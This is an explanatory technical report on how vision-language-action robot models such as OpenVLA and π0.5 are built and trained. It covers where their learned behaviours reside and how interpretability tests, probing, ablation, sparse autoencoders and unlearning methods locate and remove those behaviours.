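# Where vision-language-action robot models store learned behaviours, and how those behaviours can be removed

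## How the model turns a camera image and an instruction into movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl", and outputs movements for a robot. Researchers usually start with a vision-language model, a network that can already answer questions about pictures, and train it further on recordings of robots carrying out tasks. The model's weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training, determine what the robot does. There is no separate routine for recognising a cup or closing a gripper, so removing one behaviour requires working out which weights to change.

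The weights are divided among a few components. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one list of numbers for each region of the image. A much smaller projector converts those vectors into a form the language backbone can process. The backbone is a pretrained transformer that processes the image and instruction together. Many models also have an action expert, a separate network that generates the movement from the backbone's activations (the vectors its layers compute for a given input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed).

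These components are easiest to follow in OpenVLA. A team from Stanford, UC Berkeley, Google DeepMind and other institutions described the model in *OpenVLA* (2024) and released its weights and code. It has about seven billion weights, while most current backbones have two to four billion, according to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026). But the newer models have the same components, and *VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) used OpenVLA for its experiments on removing behaviours.

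### One control step in OpenVLA

Each step begins with a single camera frame of 224 by 224 pixels. In tests, using 384 by 384 pixels tripled the training time and brought no gain. Two vision encoders process the frame in parallel. The OpenVLA model card lists them as DINOv2 ViT-L/14 and SigLIP ViT-So400M/14. The 14 is the width of a patch in pixels, so each encoder divides the frame into 16 rows of 16 patches, 256 in all. SigLIP was trained on images with captions, and its features mostly reflect what an object is, while DINOv2 was trained on images alone and adds finer spatial detail. Together they have about 600 million weights.

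The published model code, Hugging Face's *modeling_prismatic.py*, takes each patch's two vectors from the second-to-last layer of their respective encoders and joins them end to end. The projector then processes the joined vector in three layers, though the paper describes only two. The first expands the vector to four times its length, the second converts it to the length that the backbone uses, and the third transforms it without changing its length. The projector handles every patch separately with the same weights, so it can change how the model represents a patch but cannot relate one patch to another.

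The backbone is Llama 2, a language model with seven billion weights. The code places the 256 image vectors between the marker that opens the text and the words of the instruction, and the backbone processes patches and words in the same way, as positions in one sequence. Each layer has an attention step that updates the vector at each position with information from the positions before it. After the last layer, the model scores every entry in its vocabulary and picks one. It appends that entry to the sequence and repeats the process until it has picked seven. Three entries give the change in the gripper's position, three give the change in its orientation, and the last sets whether the gripper opens or closes.

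The robot carries out this movement, the camera takes a new frame, and the cycle repeats about six times a second on a consumer graphics card (an RTX 4090). The original OpenVLA takes only the current frame as visual input and keeps no record of its earlier actions. A behaviour that lasts half a minute is therefore the result of about 180 separate predictions, each made from one frame and the same instruction.

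### From a displacement to a token and back

A language model can only output entries from its vocabulary, so *OpenVLA* represents movements as vocabulary entries. It divides the range of each movement dimension, from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, into 256 bins and assigns each bin an action token. An earlier model used the minimum and maximum instead, but then a few outliers can make the bins too wide to be useful. Llama 2's vocabulary has only 100 free places for new entries, so *OpenVLA* overwrites the 256 least used entries, which are at the end of the list.

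In BridgeData, a collection of tabletop demonstrations, the 1st percentile of movement along the x axis is −0.02873 and the 99th is 0.02831, according to a statistics file on Hugging Face. Suppose, for example, that the movement to encode is 0.0100.

1. Scaling the range to run from −1 to 1 turns 0.0100 into 2 × (0.0100 + 0.02873) / 0.05704 − 1 = 0.3580.
2. The bin edges lie 2/255 = 0.00784 apart. The value falls between 0.3569 and 0.3647, which is bin 174 counting from the bottom.
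3. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 entries, and the token is 32,000 − 174 = 31,826.
4. To decode, the program looks up the middle of bin 174, which is 0.3608, and reverses the scaling: 0.5 × (0.3608 + 1) × 0.05704 − 0.02873 = 0.01008.

Converting the number to a token and back adds 0.00008. The file gives no unit, but if it is metres, the error is 0.08 millimetres, and the largest possible error, half a bin, is about 0.11 millimetres. PyTorch's *VocabTailActionTokenizer* documents the same mapping, in which zero becomes token 31,872 and decodes to exactly zero. It also explains that two neighbouring tokens at the end of the range decode to the same value because the code's 256 edges enclose only 255 bins.

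Clipping causes larger errors than rounding. The top bin in this example decodes to 0.0282, while the largest displacement in the same file is 0.417, almost fifteen times as much. A model with this output range cannot reproduce a displacement that large in one step, however often it appeared in the demonstrations. This limit does not apply to the gripper value, because the code leaves it unscaled.

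Training treats the tokens as unrelated labels. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the correct token, so it penalizes probability placed on the next bin as much as probability placed at the far end of the range. *FAST* (2025) uses a different kind of tokenizer, which compresses a whole stretch of movement into tokens that no longer each stand for a small range of one dimension. It outperforms simple bins, most clearly on data from robots that receive many commands per second.

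### Continuous outputs and the action expert

*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) reports that OpenVLA takes a third of a second to produce one action on an A100, a data-centre processor. Two-armed robots need 25 to 50 or more commands a second. The paper's faster version, OpenVLA-OFT, keeps the encoders, projector and backbone but no longer represents movements as tokens. The backbone receives empty placeholders for all the movements it has to predict and fills them in one pass, during which each placeholder can attend to those before and after it. A small network then converts the final activations directly into numbers. Training minimises the average absolute difference between those numbers and the recorded movement. By predicting eight time steps at once, OpenVLA-OFT produces 26 times as many actions per second as OpenVLA.

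The second design adds an action expert. *π0* (2024) joins PaliGemma, a vision-language model with three billion weights, to an expert of 300 million that starts from random values. The expert works by flow matching, which turns random noise into a movement by small steps. During training the program takes a recorded stretch of movement A, draws noise ε of the same shape, chooses a time τ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

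A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. The expert receives the mixture and the backbone's activations, and learns to predict the velocity A − ε, the direction the mixture must move. In use there is no recorded movement, so the expert starts from fresh noise, predicts a velocity, moves the noise a fraction of the way, and predicts again. If the noise for one dimension starts at −0.6 and the right value is 0.2, the velocity is 0.8, and ten steps of 0.08 cover the distance.

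The usual argument for flow matching is that real demonstrations differ from each other. If half of them pass a bottle on the left and half on the right, an average of the two routes runs into the bottle, whereas flow matching can produce either route, depending on the starting noise. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Kim and colleagues compared their plain regression with diffusion, which is closely related to flow matching, and found about the same success rates.

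The expert's output positions are often called "action tokens" too, although they hold continuous numbers and don't correspond to vocabulary entries. This report calls them slots.

Models differ in how the expert connects to the backbone. According to *ROCKET* (2026), π0's backbone and expert have 18 layers each, with vectors of 2,048 numbers in the backbone and 1,024 in the expert. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes π0.5, the successor to π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, in which the expert attends to the backbone's image and text positions at every layer. Information flows only from backbone to expert. SmolVLA, a much smaller model with 450 million weights, alternates between expert layers that draw on the backbone and layers in which the slots only exchange information among themselves. GR00T N1.5 passes the features of a vision-language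 model called Eagle to a diffusion transformer, which generates the movement.

π0.5 also puts a sentence between the instruction and the movement. Given "put away the dishes", it first writes out a subtask such as "pick up the plate", and the expert then works from the subtask. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, express this as a product of two probabilities, with o for the observation, ℓ for the instruction, ℓ̂ for the subtask and a for the movement:

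p(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = p(a | o, ℓ̂) × p(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ)

The first factor does not include the original instruction, so if the robot takes the wrong object, the mistake may already appear in plain text before the expert computes anything.

### Three stages of training

The first stage of training uses images and text but no robot data. SigLIP, DINOv2 and Llama 2 were each pretrained separately, on data that their developers have not disclosed. Another group then combined them into a vision-language model called Prismatic, using about a million examples, some pairing images with text and others containing only text. During this training, the projector learns to convert the vision encoder's output into vectors the backbone can use, and the backbone adapts to those vectors. Developers often freeze the vision encoder during this stage because earlier work on vision-language models found that doing so usually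 gives better results.

The model is then trained on robot demonstrations. *OpenVLA* used 970,000 episodes from Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of datasets from many laboratories, and went through them 27 times, which took two weeks on 64 processors. This stage is imitation learning, in which training raises the probability of the recorded movement given the recorded image and instruction. The loss is computed only on the action tokens, but training updates every component, including the vision encoder. *OpenVLA* reports that updating the encoder was crucial and suggests that the pretrained version may miss fine spatial detail that a robot needs.

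π0.5 takes a longer route through this stage. Black and colleagues mixed data from many robots with web images, questions and answers, and written subtasks. Only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase came from mobile robots doing household work. The model has no action expert at all during this phase and outputs movements as FAST tokens. The expert arrives in a second phase, which specialises the model for homes. So whatever π0.5 learned in the first phase, it learned without an expert, and the expert then trained on top of a backbone that could already produce movements.

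The last stage is fine-tuning on a particular task or robot, often with very little data (10 to 150 demonstrations in the OpenVLA team's own robot tests). Here the developer chooses which components to change. One common choice is a LoRA adapter, which leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, so that the layer computes with W + BA and only B and A learn. The team compared five options on a real robot arm, using a version of the model with SigLIP as its only encoder:

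| What fine-tuning changes | Weights trained (millions) | Success rate (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 7,188.1 | 69.7% ± 7.2 |
| LoRA adapters on all linear layers, rank 32 | 97.6 | 68.2% ± 7.5 |
| Vision encoder, token embeddings and last backbone layer | 914.2 | 62.1% ± 7.9 |
| Everything except the vision encoder | 6,760.4 | 47.0% ± 6.9 |
| Token embeddings and last backbone layer | 465.1 | 30.3% ± 6.1 |

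Each row is based on only 33 attempts. The top three results are too close to rank, and the gap between the first row and the fourth is only a little over twice its standard error. Still, training 6.8 billion weights without the vision encoder apparently did worse than training fewer than a billion weights that included it. At least some of what a robot learns in fine-tuning therefore seems to require changes to the encoder. The language backbone holds most of the weights, but that is not enough reason to assume that a fine-tuned behaviour is stored there.

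### Measuring whether the robot can do the task

Most experiments on where models store behaviours use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with a single Franka Panda arm. It has four suites, each with ten tasks and 500 demonstrations. LIBERO-Spatial varies the layout, LIBERO-Object the objects and LIBERO-Goal the goal, while LIBERO-Long consists of longer tasks.

Researchers usually score these models by their closed-loop success rate, the share of full attempts in which the robot, acting on its own observations, completes the task. This differs from the accuracy of single predictions, which researchers can measure on recorded data without running the robot. In a closed loop, each movement changes the next image, so a small error puts the arm in a slightly unfamiliar position, where the next prediction is likely to be a bit worse. As a crude illustration, if every step had a 1% chance of an error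 that ruined the attempt, a 200-step attempt would succeed 13% of the time. Because errors compound like this, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) insist on closed-loop success in *Drop-Then-Recovery* when they test how much of a model a task needs.

OpenVLA reports what happened when the model's weights were stored at lower precision to save memory. With 8-bit weights, accuracy on recorded data stayed about the same, but success on a real robot fell from 71.3% to 58.1%. The 8-bit version ran at only 1.2 steps a second on a controller set up for five, and the arm no longer moved as it had in the demonstrations. The 4-bit version ran faster, and its success rate was 71.9%.

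LIBERO scores are now high. Kim and colleagues report an average of 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, against 76.5% for OpenVLA fine-tuned in the original way. But the same design's score varies with the training budget and the test set-up. Sun and colleagues measured 95.0% for OpenVLA-OFT and 91.7% for π0.5, while Grant and colleagues' results average 95.4% and 89.9%. A two-point difference between papers therefore means little, and a claim that an edit left a model's skills intact needs a baseline from the same laboratory.

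A high score also does not show that the robot is doing what the instruction asks. Grant and colleagues cite tests in which the objects were moved slightly but the instruction stayed the same. OpenVLA and π0 failed every LIBERO task, and π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time. In Grant and colleagues' own tests, a policy that reliably put a can of soup in a basket dropped it outside after they moved the basket five centimetres.

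### What counts as a learned behaviour

A learned behaviour is a tendency, acquired in training, to respond to a certain kind of situation with a certain kind of movement. The situation includes both the image and the instruction. Nobody writes this tendency down, and it can be seen only in what the robot does. Ranjan and Polyzou name three kinds of learned behaviour that an operator might want to remove after training.

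Some learned behaviours are unsafe motions. If a few dozen demonstrations show the arm handing over a knife blade first, the model learns to do the same, because imitation learning can't distinguish careless demonstrations from careful ones. The operator wants to remove this behaviour while keeping the robot's ability to pick up a knife and hand over a spoon.

Other behaviours are responses to private content. About 400 hours of π0.5's training data come from mobile robots working in real homes. A model trained on recordings like these might respond in a particular way to one family's medicine cabinet, and the family might later ask the company to remove their data and its influence. The movement may be harmless, but the behaviour is objectionable because the model retains something about those people.

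The last sort is the false shortcut. In Ranjan and Polyzou's example, the robot is told to pick up the blue cup and moves smoothly and competently, but picks up the red one. Kim and colleagues found in practice that policies on their two-armed robot could rely on accidental regularities in the camera images and neglect the instruction. They countered this during training with a technique called FiLM, which scales and shifts the visual features according to the instruction. FiLM helps a developer who is still training a model more than an operator whose model already has the fault.

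The robot may pick up the red cup instead of the blue one for several reasons. The vision encoder may produce nearly the same features for both cups. The projector may convert the red cup's features into vectors that the backbone associates with the word "blue". Or the backbone may have learned to grasp whatever is in the usual place, regardless of the instruction. Someone watching only the arm cannot tell which fault is responsible. Ranjan and Polyzou argue that editing one component can leave the cause untouched in another.

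## What it means for a component to store a behaviour, and how that is tested

An operator who wants a robot to stop picking up the red cup needs to know which component stores that behaviour. "Stores" can mean several things, so a component can pass one of the tests below and fail another.

| Claim about the component | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Its activations contain the relevant information | Linear probe | Whether the model uses the information |
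| Its activations are enough to cause the behaviour | Activation injection | Whether this component produced the information, and whether others could cause the same behaviour |
| The behaviour fails without it | Ablation | Whether it holds this behaviour or something that every behaviour needs |
| Changing its weights removes the behaviour | Weight editing | Whether the behaviour was there, or the edit blocks it from elsewhere |

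### Reading information with a linear probe

A linear probe is a small model that predicts something, such as the colour of a cup, from a component's activations. For an activation vector h it computes w · h + b, and training adjusts only w and b. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. If it fails, they may still contain the information in another form.

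A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe found. Grant and colleagues trained probes on the late layers of five VLAs to tell what kind of instruction the model had received, and the probes were over 99% accurate. But when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 96.7% of 30 attempts, compared with 86.7% with the normal instruction. For probes that predict movements, they also removed the probe's direction w from the activations, replacing each activation h with h − (w · h / w · w) w. If the robot behaves as before after this change, its behaviour did not depend on that direction, though the model may hold the same information in another direction.

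### Causing the behaviour with injected activations

Activation injection tests whether activations are enough to cause a behaviour. Grant and colleagues record a layer's activations H during a successful attempt at task A. They then run the robot on task B and overwrite the same layer ℓ at every time step t:

H(B, ℓ, t) ← H(A, ℓ, t)

If the arm carries out task A, the recorded activations were enough to produce it. The experiment needs a control, because any large disturbance might change what the arm does. On a physical arm, the recorded activations produced task A in 44 of 52 attempts, while random vectors of the same size did so in 1 of 48.

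This test does not identify which weights are responsible for the behaviour. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running total, so an activation recorded at layer 16 also includes what the earlier layers contributed. A successful injection shows that the information passes through layer 16, but an earlier layer may have computed it.

### Ablation, and a grasp with two pathways

Ablation switches a component off, usually by replacing its output with zeros, its average output, or its output on another input. The main weakness of ablation is that it can miss a component that stores a behaviour if other components store it too.

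Suppose a robot closes its gripper when a cup is within reach. Pathways A and B both detect the cup, and either one is enough to trigger the grasp. A third part, C, copies A's signal, but nothing later in the network uses the copy.

| Part | Can a probe detect the cup from it? | Does injecting its "cup" activation cause a grasp? | Does ablating it alone stop the grasp? | Does ablating it stop the grasp once A is gone? |
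|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | n/a |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | Yes | No | No | No |

Suppose pathways A and B can each trigger a grasp, and C has no effect on it. Ablating only A or only B changes nothing because the other still triggers the grasp, so a researcher who ablates one part at a time will conclude that A and B matter as little as C. Ablating both stops the grasp. Injecting either one into a run with an empty table makes the gripper close. To remove the grasp, an engineer has to change both pathways or a later part that both depend on.

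Testing combinations solves the problem in a model this small, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 36 layers has 630 pairs of layers and 7,140 sets of three.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, units that work in parallel within the attention steps, are largely responsible for producing that name. The model scores "Mary" 2.57 higher than "John", and ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

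A backup can be even harder to find than pathway B, because pathway B is active in ordinary runs. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part if researchers look only at its activation, its local influence on the output and the effect of ablating it alone. Injection helps little, because researchers cannot record the backup's active state from an ordinary run.

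Their solution is to remove the known main components first, then look for parts whose ablation now does more damage. In GPT-2 small, this ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. But the researcher must already know the main components. Removing the wrong three heads first, even ones whose removal did similar damage, lowered the figure to about 40%.

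### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had already found this kind of compensation in a much larger language model, with seven billion weights. They gave it 1,209 prompts that required a fact, such as which sport an athlete played. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's top answer.

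Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. The late feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, also compensated. They normally lower the score of the preferred answer, but they lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Earlier researchers had suspected that such compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network, but this model was trained without it.

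Researchers still disagree about the cause. An earlier study by Rushing and Nanda concluded that the compensation was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one, and that the compensating parts are at work before any ablation. They tested four language models on judging statements true or false, and varied the strength λ of the main signal. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite answer. The contribution E of a later part r to the correct answer follows roughly a straight line:

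E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose "own" is 0.5 and the slope γ is −2. In an ordinary run the part contributes −1.5, so it works against the correct answer. With the main signal at zero it contributes 0.5, which looks like a backup switching on, although the part itself has not changed. Of the 81 later parts that the main signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers selected parts linked to words for truth and falsity. They claim a straight-line relationship only between −1 and 1.

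The same formula explains why different kinds of ablation can give different results. If a neuron's activation is 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one, the midpoint is 2. Setting the neuron to 2 gives λ = 0, and copying its value from the false statement gives −1. Setting it to zero gives −2, well past the value for the false statement, so zeroing this neuron is a stronger intervention than copying.

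If Ahmad and colleagues are right, researchers may be able to find many compensating parts by examining the weights, without trying combinations of ablations. Finding a truly dormant backup of the kind in Gong and colleagues' proof would still require trying those combinations. Either way, a small effect from ablating one component is weak evidence that the component doesn't matter.

### Sparse autoencoders

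Whole layers are often too large a unit for these tests, because each one serves many behaviours. The single numbers in an activation vector are no better, since networks seem to represent more concepts than the vector has numbers, using directions that overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to recover those directions. The version that Grant and colleagues use works as follows:

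1. An encoder computes a score for each of thousands of features from the activation x. There are four or eight times as many features as numbers in x.
2. The top-k rule keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. Here k is 64.
3. Each feature has its own direction. A decoder multiplies the directions by the remaining scores and adds them up, which gives a reconstruction x̂.
4. Training reduces the reconstruction loss, the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² between the original and the reconstruction.

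For example, suppose an SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), and keeps only the highest-scoring one (k = 1). If the encoder uses the same directions, the activation (1.6, 0.9) gets scores of 1.6, 0.9 and 1.82. The SAE keeps the third feature, so the reconstruction is 1.82 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.456, 1.092). The loss is the squared error, 0.144² + 0.192² ≈ 0.058.

Some features never enter the top k, so they are never trained. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) adds a second loss term, typically weighted at 1/32, that trains these dead features to reconstruct the error left by the active ones.

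Training does not label the features, so Grant and colleagues look for features that are more active in tasks involving a concept than in tasks without it, and then ablate them while the robot works. Ablating a single feature made no difference in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations. They interpret this as evidence that several features redundantly represent each concept, though some of the features could also be like part C, which is active but unused.

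An SAE can have a low reconstruction loss and still lose information the robot needs. When Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over its 50 action slots, the SAE reproduced over 95% of the variance. But when the reconstruction replaced the original activations, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, because averaging had removed the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. In the original OpenVLA, even small reconstruction errors moved the output into the wrong action bins, and the success rate fell to zero when the reconstruction was used at any layer except the last.

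A feature also may not last beyond the layer where the SAE finds it. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven language model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer just added. This happens without any ablation. The five families include Llama 3, a later generation of OpenVLA's backbone.

### Editing the place where a behaviour seems to be

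In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a behaviour helps in choosing which weights to edit. They used 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, and located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation injection. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle. Adding noise to the name of the building reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then copy activations from the run without noise into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, and record how much of the probability returns.

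Next they used ROME, a method that rewrites one weight matrix, to make the model give a false answer, and checked whether the edits worked better where tracing had found a larger effect. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

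ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But the result also held with other editing methods, and when the goal was to erase a fact instead of replacing it. Across all these versions, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers carry. The robot in the earlier example could lose its ability to grasp in the same way, if someone edited the part that closes the gripper and left pathways A and B unchanged.

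Later work suggests that location matters more for erasing information than for changing an answer. According to *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), editing the layers that look up a fact made the old answer harder to elicit and relearn than editing locations found by tracing the output. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose the location themselves, so they did not have to find it. They trained language models on the personal details of groups of invented people, and training on each group's details could change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights.

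The researchers then applied existing unlearning methods and measured how well the changes picked out the weights that held the personal details, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The strongest method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, while a simple method that had been told which weights held the details scored 0.915. SimNPO still suppressed the email addresses almost as well. After further training on other people's details, the simple method leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO resisted equally well for phone and licence numbers. The researchers had built these models to store the details in a known location, and an ordinary model's memories may be more spread out.

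Even when the right weights have been located, removing a behaviour can damage others that the operator wants to keep if they depend on the same weights. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and the unlearning methods the same. With all three methods, models in which the unwanted knowledge was more separate from the rest lost less of what they were supposed to retain.

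### Removing a component and retraining

Another test deletes a component and then retrains the remaining model on the task. Sun and colleagues used it to show that VLAs can do without most of their language blocks on standard benchmarks. They distinguish a block's importance, which is how far performance falls immediately after the block is removed, from its recoverability, which is how well the model performs after retraining. A block can be important even if the remaining model can relearn the task without it.

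Retraining a robot after deleting part of its network tests the spare capacity of what remains. If an engineer deletes pathways A and B and retrains the robot on demonstrations of grasping, other parts of the network may learn to detect the cup and trigger the grasp. The grasp could therefore return even if the robot had relied on A and B before. If it doesn't return, the training may have been too short. The choice of demonstrations also matters, because a model retrained on examples of an unwanted behaviour can relearn it with the remaining weights.

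## What the vision encoder and the projector hold

The vision encoder determines which objects and positions the rest of the model can tell apart. Suppose it represents a red cup as (1.0, 0.2) and a blue cup as (1.0, 0.8), so that only the second number encodes the colour. If fine-tuning changes both representations to (1.0, 0.5), the projector and the backbone receive the same input for either cup and cannot tell the cups apart.

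The projector determines which words the difference corresponds to. If it maps a low second number, instead of a high one, to a vector that the backbone associates with "blue", the robot picks up the wrong cup even though the encoder has not changed. OpenVLA's projector handles each patch separately, so a relation such as "left of" has to come from the encoder or the backbone.

### What probes find in robot models

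Probes can recover a good deal of task information from a robot model's vision encoder. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) used probes on LIBERO-Goal to predict value, a score for how promising the robot's current situation is. In π0.5, the vision encoder gave the best predictions of any component tested, with an R² of 0.74 (1 would be perfect), but a random projection, which has no learned features, reached 0.56. In OpenVLA, the best result was 0.76, from a layer of the language backbone.

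There is also some evidence that the model uses the information such probes find. *FiberTune* (2026) trained a probe to predict movements from visual features and found the seven feature directions the probe relied on. In π0.5, these directions accounted for 35 to 39 times as much of the movement's sensitivity to the features as random directions did.

### What robot training does to visual features

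Training on robot data can remove visual information that the pretrained encoder had. *MAPS* (2025) and *VLA-GSE* (2026) both describe an earlier study, ReVLA, which tried to recover depth from the DINOv2 encoder inside OpenVLA. The pretrained encoder had given detailed depth maps, but after robot training the maps were nearly uniform. To remedy this, ReVLA moved the encoder's weights part of the way back to their pretrained values. The loss of depth information conflicts with a prediction in *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) that OpenVLA's features will do well at depth estimation because they include DINOv2's. OpenVLA can still grasp objects, so it must retain some spatial information, perhaps in a form that the depth test could not detect.

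Other measurements cover the whole model, so they are weaker evidence about the encoder. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) trained Qwen3-VL, an image-text model, only on robot data. Its score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, even if its encoder could still distinguish the objects.

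*Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) examined attention maps, which show how strongly each word of the instruction draws on each part of the image. After ordinary fine-tuning, OpenVLA's attention was diffuse and noisy instead of staying on the named object. *Action QFormer* (2026) found that a noticeable number of attention maps still shifted or collapsed when the encoder was frozen, so changes to the encoder may not be the only cause. One possible explanation it gives is that the backbone changed while the visual features stayed the same, so the two no longer matched.

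A fine-tuned model may also make little use of the image. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fine-tuned OpenVLA on data from a real UR5 arm. The training scores improved quickly, but further tests showed that they depended only weakly on the visual input. Repairing the encoder would have little effect on such a policy.

### Policies that stop following new instructions

The best evidence that changes to the encoder affect what a robot does comes from Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Lock-In*. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 80 to 100 demonstrations per task, nearly always with a single instruction, such as "stack blue block on green block". When they then asked for the green block on the blue one, the policy still stacked blue on green. They call this lock-in. In concept lock-in, the robot keeps choosing the object or colour from its training, and in spatial lock-in, it keeps going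 to the same place.

The standard code for fine-tuning π0.5 with LoRA restricts the backbone and the action expert to small adapters but lets every weight in the vision encoder change. Huang and colleagues suspected that the encoder was drifting away from what it had learned in pretraining, so they added a penalty to the imitation loss:

L = L(imitation) + λ‖θ − θ(pre)‖²

Here θ stands for the encoder's weights, θ(pre) for their values before fine-tuning, and λ for the strength of the penalty. The encoder can still adapt, but the penalty discourages large changes.

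Their second measure, prompt guidance, works while the robot is running. At each flow-matching step the model predicts one velocity for the trained instruction and another for the new one, and the program exaggerates the difference:

v = v(trained) + w × (v(new) − v(trained))

Suppose negative velocities move the arm towards the right cup, which it always picked up in training. The trained instruction gives a velocity of −0.5, and "put left cup to box" gives −0.3, so the arm goes right in both cases. The difference between them is 0.2. With w = 4, the velocity becomes −0.5 + 4 × 0.2 = 0.3, and the arm goes left.

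The table adds up the results for three tasks with a new object or colour and three with a new position. Each task had 20 attempts. The last column covers the trained instructions for these six tasks and for a seventh that combined both kinds of change.

| Vision encoder during fine-tuning | Prompt guidance | New object or colour | New position | Trained instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to change | Yes | 18/60 | 0/60 | 132/140 |
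| Penalised for changing | No | 50/60 | 0/60 | 137/140 |
| Frozen | Yes | 43/60 | 21/60 | 120/140 |
| Penalised for changing | Yes | 55/60 | 38/60 | 136/140 |

With guidance on, the penalty raised success on new objects and colours from 18 to 55 out of 60. It made almost no difference on the trained instructions, so testing only those would not have revealed the problem. Freezing the encoder also helped with new instructions but lowered success on the trained ones. This drop fits OpenVLA's fine-tuning results, in which training everything except the encoder worked badly.

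Encoder drift alone cannot explain spatial lock-in. With the penalty but no guidance, the robot never went to the new position. With both, it succeeded in 38 of 60 attempts, so the model must still have distinguished the two positions. The habit of going to the trained position probably lies at least partly in the adapters of the backbone or the action expert. Guidance also depends on a meaningful instruction. When the researchers changed "right plate" to "write plate" in the instruction for placing the mug, the robot went back to the left plate. Guidance changes no weights, so it suppresses the habit without erasing it.

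Huang and colleagues inferred drift from these success rates and from attention maps, without measuring how far the encoder's weights or features moved. *Action QFormer* found that attention maps can change even when the encoder is frozen. The penalty might also help by limiting how closely the model can fit a small dataset. The frozen-encoder results make drift the more likely explanation, but probing the encoder before and after fine-tuning would test this more directly.

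### Editing the encoder in image-text models

Ranjan and Polyzou edited the encoder and the projector of OpenVLA. The studies that follow used image-text models, which have the same kind of front end but output text instead of robot actions.

Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, removed concepts from Qwen2.5-VL-3B by training only its vision encoder. Their method, HFRU, has two stages:

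1. The program takes the model's own captions for pictures of the unwanted concept and replaces its name with another, so that a dog becomes, say, a rabbit. It then trains the encoder on the altered captions.
2. The model generates five answers for each picture. Reinforcement learning lowers the probability of answers that name the concept and raises the probability of those that use a broader term, such as "animal" for a dog.

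The second stage is included because the model learns to give false answers in the first. On a dataset of everyday objects and animals, 29% of its answers were unrelated to the picture after the first stage, compared with 0.25% after both.

Jia and colleagues tested forgetting with open and yes-or-no questions. In the face experiment, they asked the model to name the person in a picture, or to say whether the picture showed a particular person. NPO, an existing method that they applied to both the vision and language parts, stopped the model naming the person in 98.7% of cases, but the model still recognised the person in 98.7% of cases when asked the yes-or-no question. It also stopped naming almost everyone else. After HFRU, the model failed to name the person in 99.7% of cases and failed to recognise them in 96.3%, while its answers about other people stayed over 99% accurate.

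This comparison varies the training method as well as the components trained. In a better-controlled test, applying HFRU's own training to all the weights sharply reduced forgetting on yes-or-no questions. Jia and colleagues argue that when the language part can change, the model learns to avoid certain words because that is easier. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise describes encoder-only methods as more effective on yes-or-no questions.

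The claim that older methods leave the visual features unchanged has less support, because it rests on pictures reconstructed from activations in the model's final layer, not on measurements of the encoder. These pictures suggest that visual information about the concept survives somewhere in the network, but they cannot show where.

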